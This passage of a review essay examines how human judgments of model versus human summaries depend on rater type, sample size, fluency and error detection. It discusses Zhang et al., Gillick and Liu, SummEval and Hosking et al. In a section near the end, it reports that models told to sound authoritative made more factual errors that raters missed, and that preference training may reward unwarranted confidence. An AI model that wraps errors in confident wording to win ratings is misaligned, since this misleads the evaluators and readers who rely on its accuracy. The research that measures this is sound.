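For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues needed human summaries without these defects. They advertised on Upwork for freelancers who had written blog posts, product descriptions or the introductory text on companies' web pages. Applicants summarized five articles as a trial, and the team kept the six best. These six writers summarized 50 articles from each dataset, with three writers per article. This time the BBC articles included their opening sentences.

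The team also tried to keep the summaries similar in length. In a pilot, writers who were asked for a set number of sentences produced summaries of very different lengths, so the team asked for about 50 words instead. The model kept exceeding its word limit, so the team told it to write 25 words, and it produced about 50. In the final comparison, the freelancers' summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's 52.0.

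As a check on quality, Mechanical Turk workers scored 100 of the freelancers' summaries in the same way as before. The scores for the references and the model are averages over both datasets from the first experiment. (They differ by a few hundredths from what the earlier table implies, which is too little to matter here.)

| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
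| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model led the reference summaries by 0.34 on faithfulness, 0.67 on coherence and 0.95 on relevance. Against the freelancers' summaries, it led by 0.05 on faithfulness and 0.14 on relevance, and trailed by 0.13 on coherence. Replacing the references with the freelancers' summaries therefore removed about 85% of the model's lead on faithfulness and relevance, and all of it on coherence. These percentages are approximate because the model wrote its summaries under the first experiment's instructions, and half of them were of BBC articles with the opening sentence missing.

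In the direct comparison, six raters each saw the same 100 pairs of summaries, one by a freelancer and one by the model, without knowing which was which. Five of the raters were new recruits from Upwork, and the sixth had been one of the writers. The team rejected candidates whose answers to control questions differed too much from its own. For each pair, raters chose the better summary overall and the one with more facts, and they could call a pair equal. The team had also planned to ask about coherence and relevance, but raters in a pilot couldn't separate these from their overall preference.

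Zhang and colleagues expected the freelancers' summaries to include more facts than the model's. The freelancers paraphrased much more than the model did, and paraphrasing can fit more information into 50 words. Two measures from earlier work by Grusky, Naaman and Artzi show how much their styles differed. Both start by finding every run of consecutive words that the summary shares with the article.

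coverage = total words in copied runs / words in the summary

density = sum of (length of each copied run)² / words in the summary

Squaring makes long runs count for more, so density is roughly the length of the copied run that a typical word belongs to. Take two 50-word summaries that each share 40 words with the article. If the first copies two runs of 20 words and the second copies 20 runs of two words, both have a coverage of 0.8, but the first has a density of 16 and the second 1.6. The model's summaries had a coverage of 0.92 and a density of 12.1, while the freelancers' had 0.81 and 2.07. In ten pairs that the team checked by hand, the model sometimes copied whole sentences and the freelancers never did, although nobody had told them to avoid copying.

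The rewording made no measurable difference to how informative the summaries were. Raters judged the freelancers' summaries more informative 51.1% of the time. Overall preference was also evenly split, but raters barely agreed on it (an alpha of 0.07, compared with 0.32 for informativeness). Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model was "on par" with the writers.

### A claim that models beat freelancers 84% of the time

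A later paper, *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), appears to contradict this. It states that people preferred model summaries to those of freelance authors up to 84% of the time, and attributes the figure to Pu and colleagues, the Peking University team that declared summarization almost dead.

That team used no freelance authors, only the usual references. The 84% figure doesn't appear in the text of its paper either. The paper presents win rates in a heat map, a colored grid with a cell for each pair of systems, so the number may come from one of the cells. If so, it is a win rate over references. Xu and colleagues cite the study by Zhang and colleagues in the same passage, including the time a freelancer takes to write a summary, and may have confused the two studies. Neither study supports a win of that size over freelancers.

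The references in the Peking study had the same kinds of defects as the older ones. In summaries of groups of news stories, annotators found 62 unsupported sentences in the human versions and 5 in GPT-4's, and 73% of the human ones added information to the source rather than contradicting it. One of the team's examples is a summary of a single story, about a death at a Disneyland parking structure. The source calls it the second such incident in "several months", while the human summary says three months. The writer may have made a mistake or may have known the date of the first death.

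Xu and colleagues used the misattributed 84% figure to help justify scoring small language models by how closely their summaries resembled those of two larger models, with no human references. They have better evidence in the XSum ratings that Zhang and colleagues had collected. On those ratings, tau between ROUGE-L and relevance rose from 0.26 with the original references to 0.71 with references from Qwen1.5-72B, one of the larger models. For coherence, it fell from 0.68 to 0.50. So a model's summaries are a better guide than XSum's references to which content matters, but not to how a summary should read. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring models against other models could reward shared mistakes.

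### Does an even split mean the two are equal?

An even result can occur because two sets of summaries are equally good, or because the test was too small to detect a difference between them. An even result on a small test is therefore not enough to show that the summaries are equally good.

Suppose raters judge 100 independent pairs and choose the human summary in exactly 50. The standard error of that win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from about 40% to 60%. The result is equally compatible with readers preferring the freelancers 60% of the time in the long run and with their preferring the model 60% of the time, and either would be a clear lead. If the true figure were 60%, a test of this size would detect a difference only about half the time, and if it were 55%, about one time in six.

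Researchers who get such a result can therefore fairly say that they found no difference, but not that they showed the two are equal. To show equality, they first have to decide how small a gap to treat as no gap, and then collect enough data for the whole interval to fit within that margin. With a margin of five points either way, that takes about 385 independent pairs, even if the split comes out exactly even. With three points, it takes nearly 1,070.

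Zhang and colleagues collected six judgments on each pair, or 600 in total. If these were independent, the interval would narrow to about four points either way. But each rater supplied 100 of them, and the raters had different tastes. Suppose, for illustration, that raters' personal win rates typically vary by ten points around the average. The mean of six raters would then have a standard error of 10/√6, or about four points. With so few raters the multiplier is also larger, about 2.6 instead of 1.96, so the interval is back to roughly ten points either way. Adding pairs wouldn't narrow it much without more raters.

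The rater who had also been a writer paraphrased heavily, with a coverage of 0.86 and a density of 2.5, yet preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues see a gap between how people write and what they like to read. They may be right, but on 100 pairs the confidence interval around 57% runs from 47% to 67%, so this rater may have had no preference. The result does make it unlikely that the rater strongly favored summaries written in a style like their own.

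Zhang and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than the phrase "on par" suggests. They write that the model's quality is "getting close" to the freelancers', and that as models approach human level, studies will need larger samples and less noisy measurements. They also suspect that summarizing single news articles may soon stop being a useful test, because there are many acceptable ways to summarize one. They would prefer that researchers test summaries in a particular application, where the user's needs are clearer.

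### Were the freelancers good summarizers?

Even a much larger study would have compared the model with these six people. They were good at the task by the study's own standards, since they passed a trial and outscored the references on every measure. But their background was in blogs and marketing copy. That work teaches people to be brief and readable, but it gives them less practice than a news editor gets in condensing someone else's reporting without changing its meaning.

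The writers' working conditions weren't generous either. They earned $4 an article, which works out to between $16 and $20 an hour. Zhang and colleagues describe them as well paid, but the Mechanical Turk raters were getting $15 an hour, then California's minimum wage. An experienced editor with more time might have beaten the model comfortably, but the study doesn't show whether one would.

For some purposes, the freelancers are still the right comparison. A company that wants short news items for its newsletter would probably hire someone like them, and it would want to know whether a model could do the job about as well. Within the limits of the sample, there is decent evidence that it could. Testing whether models have reached the limit of human skill would require a comparison with better writers.

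The comparison also used an older model, Instruct Davinci, which dates from 2022 and worked from a single plain instruction with no chance to revise. Later models write much better, so a rerun with the same six freelancers might well favor the model. But the result would depend on the articles and on what the raters scored. In 2026, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested five newer models on five datasets and still found the human reference summaries ahead on informativeness and faithfulness.

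## Does the verdict depend on who is judging?

When the human summaries are weak references, changing the judges makes little difference. In *SummEval*, Fabbri and colleagues had three people who had written papers on summarization score the CNN/DailyMail references, which are highlight bullets, alongside summaries from programs released up to 2019. These experts also preferred the better programs' summaries to the references. BART, one of the best programs, averaged 4.18 out of 5 for coherence, 4.94 for consistency and 4.25 for relevance, while the references averaged 3.26, 4.47 and 3.77.

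The choice of judge matters more when the summaries are closer in quality, or when one reads better and another contains more information. In one study, the choice of judge changed which system ranked first.

### Four kinds of rater

Crowd workers, such as those on Mechanical Turk, can tell whether a short text reads well and whether it mentions a particular fact. But they often earn only a few cents a task, and few will read ten articles to judge a 100-word summary. Most also do only a few tasks in any one study, which gives them little time to learn what the researchers mean by "relevance". *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, describes evidence that these workers judge a text more by its form than its content and struggle to rate how useful or repetitive it is.

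Trained annotators have learned a study's definitions and practised applying them. Most of the "experts" in summarization research belong in this group. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), for example, three master's students with experience in summarizing opinions rated summaries of product reviews, then discussed and re-rated any whose scores differed by two points or more. Trained annotators can check each claim against the source and tell a factual error from a clumsy sentence. But they may not know the subject well, so they may not notice when a summary of a drug trial leaves out a number a doctor needs.

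Professional writers, editors and language teachers judge structure and wording for a living, so they are well placed to catch a pronoun that refers to the wrong noun or a paragraph that doesn't follow from the last. But on a technical text, they tend to miss the same kind of error as the trained annotators.

Subject specialists can tell which omissions matter and which small wording changes alter the meaning. They are less reliable judges of whether an outsider would understand the summary, because they can fill its gaps from memory.

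The labels "crowd worker" and "trained annotator" are imprecise. The crowd workers in *UniSumEval* (2024) had to answer all ten questions correctly on a test that imitated the real task, so they were closer to trained annotators than most crowd workers are. Readers often can't tell how careful a study was. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a count in which only 7 of 71 papers with human evaluations of summaries described any quality control.

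### A simple baseline moves from sixth to first

In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) used crowd workers to repeat part of the official evaluation from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, a competition for summarization programs. Each program had written a 100-word summary of ten news articles on each of 44 topics. Eight expert judges had scored every summary from 1 to 10 for overall quality and for linguistic quality (how well it read).

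Gillick and Liu chose eight systems that covered the range of expert scores. Two Mechanical Turk workers scored each summary for seven cents apiece, and the whole evaluation cost $55. System F was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article, up to 100 words.

| System | Experts: overall | Experts: linguistic | Workers: overall | Workers: linguistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
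| A | 5.16 | 5.64 | 7.03 | 7.27 |
| B | 4.84 | 5.27 | 6.78 | 6.97 |
| C | 4.50 | 4.93 | 6.51 | 6.85 |
| D | 4.20 | 4.09 | 6.15 | 6.59 |
| E | 3.91 | 4.70 | 6.19 | 6.54 |
| F (copied opening) | 3.64 | 6.70 | 7.06 | 7.78 |
| G | 3.57 | 3.43 | 5.82 | 6.33 |
| H | 3.20 | 5.23 | 5.75 | 6.06 |

The experts and the workers both thought the copied opening read best. The workers also ranked it first overall, but the experts ranked it sixth, presumably because the start of one article can't cover ten articles. Gillick and Liu conclude that amateurs either care more about readability than experts do or find it easier to spot.

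The workers ranked the baseline first, but it was statistically tied with systems A, B and C. The experts had scored all three significantly higher than the baseline. This is firm evidence that the workers missed a large gap, but not that they preferred the baseline.

The two groups also had different material. The workers saw the topic and two of the experts' reference summaries, but not the articles, so some of the difference between the groups' verdicts may come from the task. A worker who had read all ten articles might have noticed how much the baseline left out, although the references should have given the same clue.

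The workers' scores were also noisier. Two workers who scored the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average for overall quality. The identity of the judge explained 44% of the variation in workers' scores, while the system that wrote the summary explained 5%. For experts, the figures were 28% and 13%. Gillick and Liu had already rejected nearly 30% of the workers' submissions because the worker had finished in under 25 seconds, usually with identical scores. Paying ten cents instead of seven made the problem worse, perhaps because it attracted people mainly interested in the money.

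### Workers who agreed with each other but not with the experts

*SummEval* removed one of these differences by giving both groups the same instructions and the same source articles. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts each scored summaries of 100 news articles by 16 programs. The workers needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%.

Fabbri and colleagues then averaged each group's scores for every summary and compared the averages. The correlation was close to zero, so the workers' scores barely helped predict the experts' scores. *HaRiM+* (2022) plots the two sets of scores against each other and also finds no visible relationship.

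Random clicking doesn't explain this, because the workers agreed with one another fairly well. Their alpha was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for the experts' first round. The workers seem to have shared some standard. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that they formed a general impression of each summary and based all four scores on it, since their ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance looked much alike.

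Individual cases fit that explanation. One program's summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover included the words "the incident was caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since it was badly written but accurate. The workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. One of the reference summaries, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ended with an instruction to click for the latest Manchester United news. The workers scored it 4.4 for relevance and the experts 2.3.

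Xu and colleagues compared how individual raters in *SummEval* ranked the programs for relevance, and found that the experts agreed with one another more than the workers did. The comparison probably used the experts' final scores, which they had revised after seeing one another's. If so, their greater agreement is weak support for the experts.

### English teachers and GPT-2's stories

A study of short stories shows how much of the gap between crowd workers and experts depends on the task's setup. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, both cut to at most 150 words. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5.

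Some workers saw only human stories, some saw only GPT-2's, and others saw one of each for the same prompt. The team ran the human-only test on three different days with new workers each time. Three English teachers scored all the human stories and, a week later, all of GPT-2's. They did not know that a program had written the second set.

| Quality | Workers, separately: human (three days) | GPT-2 | Workers, side by side: human | GPT-2 | Teachers: human | GPT-2 |
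|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86–4.00 | 3.94 | 3.83 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Coherence | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.83 | 3.39 | 4.38 | 3.73 |
| Relevance to prompt | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 | 3.49 | 2.70 | 3.82 | 2.54 |
| Likability | 3.37–3.73 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 2.99 | 3.69 | 2.96 |

Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories or only human ones gave the two much the same scores, although GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt within a few lines. GPT-2 scored higher on some qualities on some days. Workers who saw both kinds together rated the human stories clearly higher on everything but grammar, as the teachers did. Comparing the two apparently helped them recognize what deserved a low score.

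The teachers preferred the human stories even without the direct comparison, but they also had more practice than the workers. They told the team they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most workers rated only one or two. The team hired three more teachers through Upwork, and they also preferred the human stories.

Some workers also rushed. Mechanical Turk's timer overstates the time spent on a task when a worker has several open, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions instead. One worker who averaged 360 seconds per story on the official timer had spent only 22. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people who typically took less than 40 seconds to read a story and give it four scores. Requiring workers to have a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks barely helped, because employers on the site rarely reject work and almost everyone has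 a high rating. *SummEval* used this kind of entry requirement.

Teachers cost only a little more than workers. Three ratings of 200 stories cost about $144 from workers and $187.50 from the first group of teachers.

Most studies that compare models' summaries with people's show raters both versions together, or at least have the same raters score both, so they avoid the worst of these problems. It was also far easier to find faults in GPT-2's stories than it is in a current model's summary of a news article.

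### Experts who hardly agreed

*On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) later compared summaries that were harder to rank. GPT-3.5 and several versions of BART summarized CNN/DailyMail articles. One version of BART was trained on the usual references and others on summaries by larger models. The comparison included no human summaries. Raters chose the better of two summaries for salience (coverage of the key points), coherence and overall quality, and could call a tie.

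Three crowd workers who had passed qualification tests judged each pair of summaries for 100 articles. Their average alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.064. This worried the researchers, so they carefully judged summaries of 50 articles themselves, but their own alpha was 0.044. Any two of them agreed 55% of the time, and an alpha that low implies that chance would have produced almost as much agreement.

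Even so, both groups favored the same systems, the experts by wider margins. With ties split evenly, the workers preferred GPT-3.5 to the BART model trained on reference summaries in 83.5% of cases, and the experts did in 97%. Against a BART model trained on summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the figures were 60.5% and 67%. The experts weren't neutral, since they had trained the BART models, but they judged the summaries in random order and still preferred GPT-3.5.

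On individual pairs, workers' choices poorly predicted the experts' majority choice. Chance-corrected agreement on overall quality was 0.062 for a single worker and rose only to 0.166 for the majority vote of three.

Liu, Shi and colleagues think stricter instructions might have raised the experts' agreement, but that this agreement could be "artificial" because people want different things from a summary. The experts' written explanations support this. For a story about a poll on the British monarchy, one expert chose BART's summary because it was more concise, while another preferred GPT-3.5's because it mentioned the poll again, which made the claims seem better grounded. For a story about a woman charged over a string of marriages, two experts wanted the details of the charges. The third chose the summary that said where and when she had married, partly because the other contained an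 awkward sentence.

These differences are reasonable, and if a rule settled them, the ratings would mostly measure how well raters followed the rule. But faithfulness isn't a matter of taste. Raters who disagree about whether an article gives a woman's wedding dates can check the article. Liu, Shi and colleagues didn't ask about faithfulness because they had seen few factual errors in these summaries.

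How closely judges agree also depends on what they are asked. Gillick and Liu suggested having crowd workers look for particular facts in a summary instead of judging it as a whole. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids* (2019) developed a method of that kind. In the 2022 study, workers who counted content units agreed much more closely than those who gave 1-to-5 scores.

None of these comparisons used a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether crowd workers and experts still disagree as much about current models. The gap might have narrowed, because current models write fewer of the garbled sentences that only experts penalized. It might also have widened, because the remaining faults are harder to find without close reading or knowledge of the subject.

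### Noise or taste?

Raters can disagree because some of them are careless or because they like different things. A simple model shows what carelessness can do. Suppose a share q of raters choose at random, and the rest choose the better summary with probability p. The better summary then wins at a rate of

q/2 + (1 − q)p

If p is 0.7 and half the raters are careless, the observed rate is 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60. Rearranging the formula shows why:

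observed rate − 0.5 = (1 − q)(p − 0.5)

Careless raters shrink the lead in proportion to their share of the raters. They can hide it in a small study, since detecting a true rate of 0.60 takes about four times as many comparisons as detecting one of 0.70. They can reverse it only by chance, because the share of careful raters, (1 − q), is never negative.

The story ratings fit this model fairly well. When workers saw the stories side by side, the human lead on coherence, relevance and likability was 62% to 68% as large in their ratings as in the teachers'. A lead of that size would result if about a third of the workers answered at random and the rest judged as the teachers did.

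The verdict reverses only if many raters share a bias. Suppose half the raters pick whichever summary is smoother, and the better summary is smoother only 20% of the time. The other half choose the better summary 70% of the time. The better summary then wins only 45% of comparisons (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45), and adding more raters of the same kind only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

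Gillick and Liu's baseline, a copied opening, looks like a case of this. The workers scored each of the six other systems below A, by 65% to 92% of the gap in the experts' scores. Noise would have roughly this effect. If the baseline had followed the same pattern, it would have trailed A by 1.0 to 1.4 points in the workers' scores, but it led by 0.03. Both groups also thought the baseline read best.

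The model applies only if the same pool of raters judges both summaries. If different people score each system, as in the separate tests with GPT-2's stories, one group may happen to be more generous, and that can reverse a result even if the raters have no taste in common.

A low alpha doesn't show whether raters were careless or had different tastes. If 60% of raters prefer the model's summary on every pair, two raters will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Chance agreement is also 52%, so kappa is zero and alpha is very close to zero. This is true whether every rater is wavering or 60% firmly prefer the model's summaries and 40% firmly prefer the others. An alpha near zero is therefore compatible with a real average preference for the model.

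Showing a rater the same summaries again can distinguish carelessness from firm taste, because only a careless rater will often switch. The 2009 conference did this by accident, because 226 pairs of submitted summaries were identical. On a ten-point scale, the expert judge gave both copies the same overall score in 119 cases, scores one point apart in 92, and scores two points apart in 15. So even experts are inconsistent, but only slightly.

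Karpinska and colleagues did something similar on purpose when they asked two of the teachers to re-rate 60 cases on which the two had disagreed most. About 20% of the time, one of them rejected their own earlier score as a lapse. Discussion settled 80% of the cases still in dispute, and the rest reflected how strict each teacher was. Some of the settled disagreements had arisen because one teacher didn't know a fact. By contrast, the freelance raters in the study by Zhang and colleagues barely agreed with one another, although each had steady preferences. Both explanations are therefore partly right, and taste probably accounts for more of the disagreement when the summaries are all good and people are judging which one they like.

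### Can raters tell who wrote it?

If raters dislike machine writing on principle, their verdict may depend on whether they can recognize it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested this with 69 readers with a background in machine learning, most of whom had or were studying for a doctorate. The texts were abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers, and each came in three versions: the researchers' original, one that Llama 3.1 8B (a small model from Meta) wrote from the full paper, and the original as edited by the same model. All the originals predated the release of ChatGPT.

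About half the readers had to guess where an abstract came from. They were right 35 times out of 98, when chance would give about 33. They recognized only 3 of the 33 abstracts written entirely by a machine, and thought 20 of the 33 were human work. They correctly identified 14 of the 32 abstracts written by a person alone. Their reasons were often plausible but wrong. For example, one reader took complicated phrasing in a human abstract as a sign of a machine, and another praised a machine's abstract as the work of an educated researcher who understood the problem.

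Text from earlier models was easier to identify as machine-written. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* describes studies in which English teachers or trained raters could identify it.

The other readers knew the source of each version. Readers in both groups saw all three versions of a paper's abstract together and chose a favorite. Those who were guessing showed no significant preference. Of those who knew, 55% chose the human abstract that the model had edited. Labels also seemed to affect trust, which the readers rated on a scale from −2 to 2:

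| Abstract | Source hidden | Source shown |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human, edited by model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosing the source increases trust. But the increase was large only for abstracts with a human author, and the model's abstracts went from the highest average to the lowest. These shifts could be partly chance, because the two columns represent different people and there were only 69 readers in all.

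A cleaner test is to put different labels on the same text. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which people rated texts far higher when they were labeled "Human" than when the same texts were labeled "AI". They also cite work in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned their source.

Labelling summaries as human or machine-written biases every rater in the same direction, so it can reverse a result, which carelessness can't. The comparison with freelance news writers and the 2026 study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues both avoided this by hiding who wrote each summary. Their raters may still have guessed, but if those guesses were no more accurate than the ones about abstracts, any prejudice against machines would have affected the human summaries about as often as the models'.

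## Do raters reward fluent writing over accurate content?

A rater can tell in seconds whether a summary reads well. Catching a wrong figure takes longer, because the rater has to find the matching passage in the source. Catching an omission takes longer still, because the rater has to read the whole source and decide what mattered. A rater in a hurry will therefore choose mostly on style. If models write more smoothly than people but make more mistakes, this habit would raise their ratings relative to people's.

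### What missed errors do to a win rate

Suppose raters prefer the model's style to the human's in 60% of pairs. One in five of the model's summaries contains an error, the human summaries contain none, and a rater who notices an error always picks the other summary. If errors are as common in the summaries that raters like as in the rest, then

model's win rate = 0.6 × (1 − 0.2 × share of errors noticed)

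Raters who notice 30% of the errors prefer the model's summaries to people's 56% of the time. For the same summaries, this falls to 48% among raters who notice every error. Raters would have to notice five in six errors to prefer each equally often.

Adding raters doesn't necessarily help. If three raters each have a 30% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least two of them notice it is only about 22%, so a majority vote can overrule the one person who caught it.

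The example favors the human writers by assuming they make no errors. If they made errors as often as the model, and raters noticed them as readily, the model would win 57% of comparisons even with perfect checking. Missed errors can give the model an undeserved win only if it makes more of them than the human writer. They can also make a deserved win larger if errors are harder to spot in the model's prose.

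### Ratings with and without the article

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues compared four ways of judging the same news summaries. In one, Mechanical Turk workers scored how good each summary seemed, from 1 to 5, without seeing the article. In another, they had the article and scored how well the summary covered its important points. In the third, they scored how closely each summary's content matched the reference summary. The fourth method was counting content units.

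The researchers wrote these units (in full, "atomic content units") themselves. For each sentence of a reference summary, they wrote one unit for the main statement and one for each further fact, repeating just enough of the main statement for the unit to make sense alone. They wrote about 5,600 units from the reference summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. Workers who had passed a qualification test then checked whether each unit appeared in a system's summary. They could see the reference summary for context and didn't need to read the article.

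The team first used 100 articles to compare 12 programs trained for summarization. Reading the article barely changed how the programs compared. Their average scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.926, where 1 is a perfect match. In a small follow-up with four workers, a worker's scores with the article correlated more closely with that worker's own scores without it (0.404) than with the scores of other people who had read the same article (0.188).

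Length explains some of the agreement between the two methods. Longer summaries scored higher both without the article (a correlation of 0.833) and with it (0.875). Removing the effect of length with a partial correlation lowers the agreement from 0.926 to about 0.74, though this is a rough figure because there were only 12 programs.

The team then compared GPT-3 with three other models.

| Summary | Average words | Score without article | Score with article | Match to reference | Content units found |
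|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.268 |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.367 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.429 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.295 |
| References | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3 ranked first under both methods that didn't use the reference summary and last under both that did. Workers preferred its summaries even before they had read the articles. Length can't explain its lead over BART, because the two models' summaries were equally long.

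Some of this preference may be justified, because a coherent summary full of specific details looks good to someone without the article and often is good. GPT-3 also came last partly because of the references. The other three models had trained on highlight bullets like these and had learned which facts their writers tend to pick, while GPT-3 had only an instruction. The study is good evidence that workers' scores depend heavily on how a summary looks, but it doesn't show that workers overlook false statements, because none of the four methods included a question about errors.

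### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined how errors, including false statements, affect ratings of model outputs. Models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One group of crowd workers marked each output for ten kinds of error, and another group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less.

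In their second experiment, the researchers varied the tone by adding a hidden instruction telling the model to sound either unsure of itself or authoritative. Workers again looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the percentage of outputs with an error, leaving out refusals. An output "misrepresents the request" if it changes information in the text the model received, which for a summary is the article.

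| Instruction | Factual error: workers | Researchers | Misrepresents the request: workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the authoritative outputs, while the workers found the fewest there. If every error the workers marked was real, they caught at most 57% of the factual errors in the unsure outputs, 21% in the ordinary ones and 9% in the authoritative ones, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. By the same measure, they caught about a third of the misrepresentations in ordinary outputs, so the 30% in the worked case is plausible.

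These percentages are rough. The 300 outputs came from five sets of instructions, so each of the researchers' figures is based on about 60 outputs at most, and the researchers knew what they expected to find. If they used the most common answer among the workers, as in their first experiment, errors that only one worker noticed would not have been counted. Still, the gap for authoritative outputs is too wide for sampling error to explain, since the margin of error around 24.6% is about 11 points with 60 outputs.

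More assertive outputs also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues worried that training on human preferences would therefore make models sound more confident without making them more accurate. As preliminary evidence, they found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained intensively on preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs had the same quality score.

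They also wrote that human reference texts got the lowest quality scores of all, but this was true only among workers who had also checked for errors, and by just 0.01 of a point. Workers who gave only an overall score ranked the references third of five.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. Researchers have since tried other ways to avoid the problem. The 2026 study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues scored content and style separately, and two recent studies of medical summaries tested what readers understood.

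### What people can do with a summary

Before declaring summarization almost dead, the same Peking University team evaluated summaries with tasks instead of ratings. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) gave graduate students either a full news article or a summary of it. The three tasks were answering four questions about each article, tagging articles by topic, and judging how similar two articles were. The summaries came from people and from eight programs, and the team kept them to similar lengths. Each student saw only one version of any article, so nobody could answer from memory of another version.

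The team wrote one set of questions from the human summaries and another from the full articles, and recruited different students for each. They scored the answers by their overlap with the correct answer:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in student's answer + words in correct answer)

The table gives F1 for the questions and topic tags. For similarity, it gives the rank correlation between the students' judgments and the dataset's scores.

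| Text | Questions from human summary | Questions from article | Topic tags | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Human summary | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| BRIO | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Opening sentences | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

Students tagged topics slightly better with GPT-3's summaries than with any other program's, although all the tagging scores were close. But they answered questions worse with GPT-3's summaries than with BRIO's, or even with the article's opening sentences. One article was about a widower who had apparently jumped from a bridge where he used to walk with his wife. GPT-3's summary was a single sentence without names or dates, while BRIO's included both names, both ages and the dates he went missing and was found.

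In the 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues, raters had overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's news summaries to BRIO's. But BRIO's summaries were more useful than GPT-3's for answering questions about the article. So were the human summaries used for the questions, which were CNN/DailyMail bullets, a kind that raters reliably dislike. The summaries people like best can therefore be worse for finding particular facts. The raters aren't necessarily wrong, since someone who only wants the gist loses little if a summary leaves out the date.

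Students took about 212 seconds to answer a set of questions using the full article, and an average of 61% less time using a summary.

The human summary scored 0.75 on questions the team had written from it and 0.37 on questions from the article. A comprehension test can therefore favor a summary simply because the questions came from it.

### Similar ratings, different understanding

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, collected ratings and test answers from the same readers. They used the abstracts of 50 biomedical papers, each with a human-written summary for the general public. GPT-4 wrote six more versions of each summary. One followed a general instruction, four each emphasized a single quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), and one emphasized all four qualities.

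The readers were 150 Mechanical Turk workers without medical training, who gave 1,346 complete responses. They read a summary, answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and results, and rated the summary for simplicity and coherence. They then wrote down what they could remember without looking. They saw the original abstract only after that, when they rated the summary's informativeness, faithfulness and background explanation.

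The ratings barely separated GPT-4 from the human writers. None of its versions scored significantly higher on any quality, and only one scored significantly lower, on background explanation. Standard readability formulas, which are based mostly on the length of words and sentences, favored GPT-4. Yet readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. (Guo and colleagues show the size of the gap only in a chart.)

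If ratings track polish and test scores track content, this is the expected result, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Llama 3, a Meta model, wrote the questions, and Guo and colleagues don't specify which text it worked from. If it worked from the human summary, the test favored that summary in the same way the news experiment did. Second, the difference was not significant in the memory task, which is a useful check because it involved no questions, although the paper's discussion describes recall as better with human summaries too.

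The responses were also noisy. Of the 1,346 collected, 459 passed an attention check and took a typical amount of time. Among readers who called themselves experts on a topic, 21% answered all three questions correctly, compared with 53% of those who had never encountered it. The self-described experts also spent less time on the task. Rushed responses may therefore explain some of the similarity in the ratings.

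The ratings did have some value. For each of the five qualities, including coherence and simplicity, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a test score about four or five percentage points higher in the filtered responses.

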